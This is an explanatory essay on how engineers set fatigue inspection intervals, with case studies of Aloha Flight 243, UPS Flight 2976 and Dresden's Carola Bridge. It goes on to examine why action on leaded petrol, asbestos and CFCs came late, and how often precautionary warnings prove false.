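Engineers decide how often to inspect a part by calculating how many load cycles a crack takes to grow from the smallest size that inspectors reliably find to the critical size, at which the part could break under a load it has to withstand. They set the inspection interval to half that number of cycles or less, so that inspectors have more than one chance to find the crack.

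The usual starting point for the growth time is a formula that the engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues developed in the early 1960s:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C(\Delta K)^m, \qquad \Delta K = \Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

Here $a$ is the crack size (half the crack's length, if it is in the middle of a wide plate), and $N$ is the number of load cycles. $\Delta\sigma$ is the range of stress in each cycle, and $\Delta K$ measures how strongly that variation acts at the crack's tip. $C$ and $m$ depend on the material and come from laboratory tests.

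Take $C = 10^{-10}$ (for growth in metres per cycle and stress in megapascals), $m = 3$ and $\Delta\sigma = 100$ MPa. The growth rate is then about $5.57 \times 10^{-4}\, a^{1.5}$ metres per cycle. Adding up the cycles from an initial size $a_0$ to a critical size $a_c$ gives

$$N = \frac{2}{C\,\Delta\sigma^3\,\pi^{1.5}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_0}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_c}}\right) \approx 3{,}590\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_0}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_c}}\right)$$

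For growth from 2 mm to 50 mm, the term in brackets is 22.4 − 4.5, so the crack takes about 64,000 cycles. Inspections every 32,000 cycles would detect it at least twice during that growth, if they work. An aircraft that makes four flights a day, with one load cycle per flight, would be inspected once every 22 years.

| Case | Growth time (cycles) | Interval (half of it) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find 2 mm, critical size 50 mm | 64,000 | 32,000 |
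| Inspectors find only 10 mm | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Inspectors find 1 mm | 98,000 | 49,000 |
| Critical size 100 mm instead of 50 mm | 69,000 | 34,000 |
| Stress range 20% higher | 37,000 | 19,000 |

A crack grows 125 times as fast at 50 mm as at 2 mm, so it is small for most of its life. Finding smaller cracks therefore gains much more time than building a structure that can survive bigger ones. For the same reason, it is dangerous to overestimate what inspectors can find. If they can find only cracks of 10 mm or longer but the airline still inspects every 32,000 cycles, about 38% of cracks will grow from 10 mm to the critical size between two inspections.

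The last row matters when people start using an aircraft differently. Lincoln reports that the Air Force's training command changed how it flew its T-38 jets without telling the maintenance engineers. The engineers left the inspection intervals unchanged, and the Air Force had a structural failure.

### Why a second inspection may miss the same crack

Inspectors sometimes miss a large crack and sometimes spot a tiny one, so engineers define "reliably found" by the probability of detection. They estimate it by giving inspectors test pieces with known cracks and recording the share they find at each size. A crack size commonly counts as reliably found if inspectors detect it at least 90% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence. One way to show this is to find all 29 cracks of that size in a test of 29, because inspectors with a true detection rate of only 90% would do so less than 5% of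 the time.

Repeated inspections probably often miss the same cracks. If misses were independent, two inspections that each miss 10% of cracks would together miss only 1%. But suppose that eight of 100 cracks lie under sealant, where the method cannot detect them, and inspectors overlook two of the other 92 by chance, so the first inspection misses ten. The second will very likely find those two, but it will miss the same eight, and so will a third. Running the same analysis tool every month on unchanged software is an extreme case, since it produces the same warnings each time.

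Cracks become easier to find as they grow, and one that measured 2 mm at one inspection will be about 5.5 mm long 32,000 cycles later. Changing the inspection method can help more. Eddy-current testing, for instance, induces small electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs these currents even under a layer of paint.

### When many small cracks join

The calculation above follows a single crack, but many small cracks can suddenly join into one long one. This happened on 28 April 1988 to Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that had made nearly 90,000 flights. Small fatigue cracks had formed at many rivet holes in the same row, and when they joined, the aircraft lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. One passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but didn't tell the crew.

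Suppose rivets are 25 mm apart and cracks at five neighbouring rivets join. The resulting crack is more than 100 mm long, so its half-length exceeds the critical size of 50 mm in the example. Yet each original crack may have measured only a few millimetres, and an engineer who assessed them separately would have expected tens of thousands more cycles before failure. The cracks also weaken the strips of metal between them, so the joint can fail even sooner.

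Better inspection only partly solves the problem, because inspectors would have to find very small cracks at thousands of rivets. *Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) describes an FAA rule meant to keep aircraft with such widespread damage from flying. Manufacturers must state how many flights or hours their engineering evidence covers, and airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond that limit. The rule brought back a kind of fixed life to back up inspection, more than 20 years after the Aloha accident.

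### UPS Flight 2976

An inspection interval protects people only if engineers know how fast cracks grow, inspectors can see the part, and damage becomes visible before the structure fails. Both the growth estimate and the inspections went wrong for UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo jet whose left engine tore off the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

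Two metal lugs at the back of the engine's support hold a steel bearing, which is a ball inside a ring. A bolt through the bearing attaches the lugs to the wing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* attributes about 75% of the ring's fracture surface to fatigue. The cracks started all the way round a groove on the inside of the ring. Both lugs also broke, and the investigators found fatigue cracks in each.

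Ten similar bearings had already failed on other MD-11s, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). Boeing, which took over the aircraft's manufacturer in 1997, received the first report in 2002. In September 2007 mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing concluded this was "not a safety issue". It expected almost no growth in the lug crack, thought one lug would hold if the other failed, and relied on mechanics looking at the assembly every 30 months.

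None of this protected Flight 2976. One broken ring could damage both lugs, so they were not independent. The broken ring also changed how the load was shared, which can invalidate an estimate of crack growth. Under Paris's law with $m = 3$, doubling the stress range on a cracked lug makes the crack grow eight times as fast, which would cut the 64,000 cycles in the example to 8,000. UPS scheduled the visual checks every 72 months. The last ones were on 28 October 2021, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, so the next were not due until 2027. Mechanics had lubricated the bearings 17 days before the crash, but that task was separate from the visual checks.

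A more thorough inspection of the lugs was due only after a set number of cycles. In 2014 Boeing applied to postpone it, based on a calculation of fatigue life, and the FAA agreed.

| Cycles | Event |
|---|---|
| 6,058 | Mechanics find the cracked lug on another MD-11 in 2007 |
| 19,900 | Original deadline for the first thorough lug inspection |
| 21,043 | Flight 2976 crashes |
| 29,260 | Deadline after the extension (the NTSB gives 29,200) |

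Under the original deadline, the aircraft would have had this inspection at least 1,143 cycles before it crashed. It is uncertain whether inspectors would have found a crack by then. But the 2007 aircraft had developed one in less than a third of the original period, and that observation should have outweighed a calculation. Insurance Journal's *UPS Plane That Crashed Had 'Fatigue Cracks' in Engine Mount* (2025) quotes former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti making a similar point about the new deadline: "this part failed long before that interval."

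Of the ten earlier failures, Boeing knew of seven and the FAA knew of four, but only two were known to both. An FAA adviser testified that news of the actual lug crack in 2007 had never entered Boeing's process for reporting safety problems to the agency. Boeing files about 4,000 such reports a year, of which 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action, so a report that understates a problem can easily get lost.

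Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and told airlines about the new part in 2008, in a type of letter it normally used for routine information. The letter did not mention cracked lugs. UPS decided it did not need to act. The companies still dispute who should have done more. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed* (2026) reports that Boeing added a more detailed bearing check to its maintenance manual but not to the schedule that would have made it compulsory. UPS never required the check. Problems with these bearings are hard to see without removing the engine, so a quick look was a poor substitute for the detailed check.

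After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three. The airline retired the fleet. In May 2026 the FAA allowed other MD-11s to fly again with redesigned bearings and more frequent inspections.

### The Carola Bridge

Inspectors could have examined the MD-11's bearing by removing an engine, but the damage in Dresden's Carola Bridge was inside the concrete. At 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024, about 100 metres of the bridge's tram deck fell into the Elbe. One of the last trams had crossed about 20 minutes earlier, according to Bridgeweb, and nobody was hurt.

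The bridge, which opened in 1971, was made of prestressed concrete. Stretched steel wires squeeze this kind of concrete so that it can span long distances without cracking. The wires run through ducts, which builders later fill with mortar. The City of Dresden's expert summary, *Dresden, Carolabrücke Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), concludes that the first cracks in the wires very probably formed during construction, when some wires stayed in unfilled ducts for a long time.

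*Corrosion of the Carola Bridge* describes the likely process. Moisture condensed in the ducts and reacted with the steel, releasing hydrogen that cracked the stretched wires. The alkaline mortar then stopped the corrosion but left the cracks in place. Over the following decades, passing trams made the cracks grow by fatigue until one wire after another broke. Because the damage began without any traffic, an engineer who assumed the wires were sound in 1971 and estimated the bridge's remaining life from the number of trams would have badly overestimated it.

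German engineers had known since the 1990s that this type of steel was vulnerable. Official guidelines allowed a bridge to stay open if calculations showed that cracks would appear in the concrete well before a collapse. The Carola Bridge passed this test in 1996. In 2000 inspectors recorded fine cracks across the deck. Engineers attributed them to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under a constant load, and nobody considered that wires might be breaking. Creep was a reasonable explanation because it also seemed to explain why one of the bridge's hinges had already sunk by about 30 centimetres.

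Larger cracks never appeared. The engineer Steffen Marx told the city in *Carolabrücke in Dresden Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025) that many of the visible cracks were under 0.2 mm wide, below the official limit, and that those above the piers hardly changed over time. The dense steel in the concrete kept cracks narrow. A connection to the neighbouring road deck also carried part of the load, which may have prevented a collapse for years but hid how weak the tram deck had become. According to Bridgeweb, the most informative cracks would have formed under the road surface and tram tracks.

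Weather and traffic together triggered the collapse. After two hot weeks, the air cooled sharply that night while the river still warmed the bridge from below, which bent the deck upwards and put more load on the remaining wires. The last tram probably broke some of them. According to Marx's interim findings, more than 68% of the tendons (bundles of wires) in the collapsed section were severely damaged (Bridgeweb, 2024).

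More frequent inspections of the same kind would probably not have helped. Marx considers acoustic measurement the only way to detect such damage (TU Dresden, *Expert report on the collapse of the Carola Bridge*, 2024). Sensors on the concrete pick up the sound of a wire breaking. Dresden's public prosecutors found no grounds for criminal charges and noted that nobody had required or ordered this monitoring (Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden, *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, 2026). It had seemed unnecessary because the calculations predicted visible cracks.

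Acoustic monitoring detects only the wires that break while it is running. Some of the Carola Bridge's wires broke during construction or soon afterwards, so sensors installed in 2015, for example, would have missed those breaks. They would still have shown that wires were continuing to break, which contradicted the explanation that the concrete was merely creeping. After the collapse, the city used such sensors on the two surviving decks. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers watched for further deterioration until the city decided what to do with the decks, both of which it has since demolished.

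Knowing what to look for has already helped engineers catch damage in other bridges. In June 2026 Dresden closed another bridge made with the same steel after finding damage, and new defects appeared after the closure, according to n-tv's *Brücke in Dresden droht einzustürzen* (2026). A motorway bridge in Berlin closed in March 2025 after inspectors found cracks, and demolition began before it could fall.

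Software engineers can't copy the interval calculation directly, because a dormant defect doesn't grow. Microsoft's July defect was no easier to see in November than on the first day, so repeating the same code review every few months would have achieved little. An overload test is more like the cold test of the F-111's wings, because it can trigger a hidden fault while nobody depends on the system. An AI agent's early mistake does spread as the agent builds on it, but developers choosing how often to save checkpoints have no equivalent of Paris's law for predicting how fast it will spread.

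## Decades from warning to action on leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs

The collapse of the Carola Bridge came as a surprise because engineers had misread its cracks. Doctors and factory inspectors, however, correctly described the dangers of leaded petrol and asbestos decades before governments acted effectively. Warnings about CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, led to action much sooner. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues collected such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) for the EU's European Environment Agency, which published a second volume in 2013.

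| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1923 | 1879 (start of modern mining) | 1930s |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1898 | 1974 |
| Strong evidence | 1965–1979 | 1930 (asbestosis), 1955 (lung cancer), 1960 (mesothelioma) | 1985 |
| First major restriction | Early 1970s | 1931 (UK) | 1978 (US) |
| Final phase-out | 1995 in the US, 2021 worldwide | 1999 in the UK, none worldwide | 1996 in industrialised countries, 2010 elsewhere |

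Part of each delay passed before anyone could see the harm, and part of it passed after the evidence was good.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting fuel too early. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a year later a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about lead dust on busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk, GM chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

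Sales of leaded petrol began in 1923. In October 1924 workers who handled the lead additive in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died within about a week. The government called a conference for May 1925. Midgley, the additive's inventor, told a reporter that its defence would rest largely on experience in the field, according to The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925). At the conference Emery Hayhurst, a health official and paid consultant to the additive's maker, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

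Hayhurst's 27 months were too short to reveal the slow poisoning that Henderson feared. A committee of scientists then examined 252 people over seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for about 40 years the manufacturers ran and paid for all studies of the additive.

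The leaded petrol industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others at the same plant, and later with farmers outside Mexico City. He found lead in all of them and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson had learned to measure traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he published evidence that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that Kehoe's comparison groups had been contaminated too.

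The harm to children probably began within a few years of the first sales, but it had no obvious symptoms. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported on the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, by about five points on average. No parent or teacher would notice a loss of five points in one child. But in a population with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point drop raises the share of people below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and more than halves the share above 130.

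Most of the 43 years between the first warning and Patterson's paper was therefore detection lag. Regulators acted within another eight years, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers needed to meet a 1970 air pollution law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also restricted lead on health grounds in 1973, because it feared someone might invent a converter that worked with leaded fuel, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991.

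Other countries took much longer. In the early 2000s, 117 of them still used leaded petrol, and Algeria used up its last stocks in July 2021, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). The last sale came 99 years after the first warning and 48 years after the American rule of 1973.

### Asbestos

In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg note in *Asbestos* that nobody checked his claim. British officials looked into the matter in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act, but by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had stopped covering asbestos workers.

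In 1930, Merewether and Price established that long exposure to asbestos dust caused lung disease. In their study of 363 asbestos workers for the British government, 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job had asbestosis, and none with less than four years did. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out workers who had quit due to illness. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. The rules also did not cover builders and others who used asbestos products, even though they were often exposed to worse dust than factory workers.

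Lung cancer caused by asbestos usually appears 20 to 25 years after the first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears after about 40. The epidemiologist Richard Doll reported in 1955 that long-term asbestos workers in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 Wagner and his colleagues found that 45 of 47 South African mesothelioma patients had been exposed to asbestos. For some of them, the only known contact was playing on waste dumps as children.

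Lucy Deane could not have found the link with mesothelioma in 1898, because very few people had been breathing the dust for long enough. The long delay before the disease appeared also made it easier to defend waiting, though it doesn't explain why Britain took 39 years after Wagner's paper to ban asbestos. New evidence of disease reflected dust levels from 20 to 40 years earlier, and factories had become cleaner since. Officials could say that present conditions were probably safe, and nobody could test this for decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". An AI company could likewise say that its current model is probably safe whenever someone traces a harm to a model it has already replaced.

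Asbestos workers drew confidence from their healthy retired colleagues, a group that excluded those who had died. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers told him about retirees who still came to the annual pensioners' party in good health.

### Why action on CFCs came sooner

Midgley also invented CFCs, as a safer coolant for refrigerators. They are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

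The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays four years later, and the European Community agreed on a voluntary production limit in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production.

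The subtitle of *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* calls the action on CFCs an "immediate global response", but Mégie (2006) points out that international rules against the worst effects came only in the mid-1980s. The thirteen years from warning to action were still short compared with asbestos, largely because the CFC warning came from chemistry and did not depend on people falling ill first. People had already used CFCs for about 40 years before the warning, however.

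People often credit substitutes for the quick action on CFCs, and they did help with spray cans, which can use other gases or a simple pump. The first ban would have cost little even if Molina and Rowland had been wrong. But leaded petrol and asbestos had substitutes too. Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, and some American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s. Who could sell the substitute may have mattered more. Chemical companies that made CFCs could expect to make the replacements, whereas any farmer with a still could make alcohol for fuel.

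CFCs also had few producers. Greenpeace (2018) quotes figures from the late 1980s of 39 manufacturers with sales of over $1 billion a year. A treaty is easier to enforce on 39 companies than on everyone who installs insulation, but it isn't necessarily easier to adopt. A single company, Ethyl, dominated the American trade in lead additives and used this position to keep alcohol blends off the market.

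The ozone hole was a better signal than anything available for lead or asbestos because scientists could measure it with instruments and did not have to rely on patients' histories of exposure. The Montreal Protocol also allowed governments to start with modest cuts and tighten them later, so the negotiators of 1987 did not have to settle every scientific dispute before they signed. Scientific assessments every four years shaped the later changes, according to a case study for Britain's Research Excellence Framework. By March 1989, ministers meeting in Brussels had accepted that production of the listed CFCs had to end completely. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, still put the outcome down to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

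### What held up action on lead and asbestos

Scientific uncertainty explains part of the delay. Smoking, for example, made it hard to tell which lung cancers asbestos had caused. Asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold and smoking alone tenfold, but together they raised it more than fiftyfold. Yet officials drew very different conclusions from similar evidence. Germany began compensating workers for asbestos-related lung cancer in 1943, but Britain only in the mid-1980s. The North American insurers, who would have had to pay for a mistake, acted 13 years before the first British rules.

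Industry-funded research did more damage in the case of lead, because for decades there was hardly any other research on it. It explains less of the delay over asbestos, since the British government's own study had established the danger of asbestosis by 1930. An asbestos company, Turner Brothers, also asked Doll to study its workers. Its directors tried to suppress the result but he published it, so control over publication may matter more than the source of funding.

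In at least one case, the burden of proof clearly affected the outcome. Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont sued to stop the EPA's 1973 lead rule, and a court struck it down as "arbitrary and capricious". On appeal, judges upheld the same rule because the law allowed regulation to "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The science had hardly changed between the two rulings. In Britain, the government asked a research panel in the 1980s whether the evidence *proved* that lead was doing children obvious harm, a much harder test than whether harm was likely.

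Sunk investment also fits the facts well as an explanation for the delay. GM defended lead while it owned a share of Ethyl. It sold Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that its new cars would have converters that required unleaded fuel, though it had little choice under the new pollution law. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him that the company's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so a safer additive wasn't worth $100 million of research. Needleman was an opponent of the company, and the conversation took place after a good deal of wine. There is firmer evidence that industry overstated the drawbacks of removing lead. A 1973 newspaper advertisement claimed that it would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

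Investment and the burden of proof look like the stronger explanations, because they determined who had a motive to produce evidence and how much of it regulators demanded. But three cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, and people who took part in the disputes wrote the histories. Needleman's research was central to the fight over lead, and Gee had been a trade union's safety adviser.

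### Harm that continues after a ban

A ban on asbestos does not protect people who have already inhaled it. Suppose each year of a country's asbestos use causes 1,000 deaths, each exactly 40 years after exposure. If the country bans asbestos after at least 40 years of steady use, 1,000 people will still die each year for the next 40 years, or 40,000 in total. These deaths are committed harm, meaning harm that no later decision about its cause can prevent.

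Asbestos imports into the EU peaked in the mid-1970s, but a 1999 forecast cited by Gee and Greenberg put the number of mesothelioma cases over the following 35 years at about 250,000. They also cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030. By that estimate, the 28-year delay accounts for about 65% of the cases, and a 1965 ban would have come too late to prevent the rest.

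Asbestos also stays in buildings after a ban. A London surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student and trainee, he had used hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation. Lead levels in children's blood fell fairly soon after countries removed lead from petrol, but most of the damage it had already done is permanent, and it remains in soil and dust.

Some CFCs last more than a century in the atmosphere, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. Eos reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over Antarctica. The Antarctic date is 79 years after the Montreal Protocol.

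Even that forecast assumes that emissions keep falling. Manufacturers are still allowed to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann (2026) estimates that about 3.6% of the amount produced for this use escapes, compared with 0.5% in the study's reference case, and that the leaks could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by seven years (range 6 to 11). According to figures reported by MIT, cutting leakage to 0.5% would avoid that delay, and stopping it completely would bring recovery forward by only one more year.

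It will take years to see whether the forecast is right, because one year's hole is weak evidence of the trend. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was among the smallest in decades, but the weather caused a greater ozone loss in 2026. NOAA (2026) still considers the long-term recovery on track. The WMO warned in September that the network that can track the recovery is shrinking (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)).

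Committed harm makes early action politically unrewarding. A minister who bans asbestos imposes costs immediately but will probably not live to see the number of cancers fall. In slides on the agency's second report, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) says that the costs of action are short-term and easy to calculate, while the benefits are often distant and spread over many people. For CFCs, it cites a UN estimate of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided.

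### Whether early warnings are usually right

People still write about the warnings over lead, asbestos and CFCs because they proved correct, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often similar warnings are wrong. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report had the same selection bias. Its editors invited industry to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but no suitable example emerged.

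In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 alleged false alarms. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the American swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

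Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They started from complaints about regulation, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to follow every warning from when it was first made. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. For example, fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain, although no government restricted the vaccine. Some of the unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms too.

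Critics of the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict a suspected hazard before they have proof, object that restrictions also harm people. The risk analyst John Graham argues that the halt in building American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities had been cancelling plants for financial reasons years earlier. That weakens Graham's example but not the broader objection. In 1967 *The Lancet* opposed a total ban on asbestos, arguing that its use in fire protection could save more lives than it endangered. The journal badly underestimated the deaths, but it was right to weigh them against the lives saved.

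Governments can also overreact to a real hazard. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) projected that clean-up would cost several billion dollars that year and described asbestos as probably the most feared contaminant on Earth. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* argues that opposition to precaution comes from vested interests and from scientists who wait for very strong evidence. This is true of Ethyl and Kehoe, but it does not address the objection that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

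Regulators should demand less proof of harm when proof takes longer to obtain. Suppose a warning has a 20% chance of being right, and if it is, each year of use will eventually kill 1,000 people. Waiting one year for proof would lead to 200 deaths on average, while waiting 30 years would lead to 6,000. The longer wait justifies a much more expensive restriction on the same evidence. Four in five such warnings will still be wrong, and some of the resulting restrictions will be expensive, so restrictions should be as cheap and as easy to lift as possible.

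Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning proves false, as with the swine flu programme. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a US base fell ill with a virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic, and one died. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. This calculation leaves out the deaths the campaign caused.

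One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Other officials feared that people would die while the doses were on their way. They may have been right about a virus that spreads in weeks, but a regulator has more time to start with a limited measure when a hazard takes decades to cause harm. The United States did this when it banned CFCs from spray cans but still allowed them in refrigerators.
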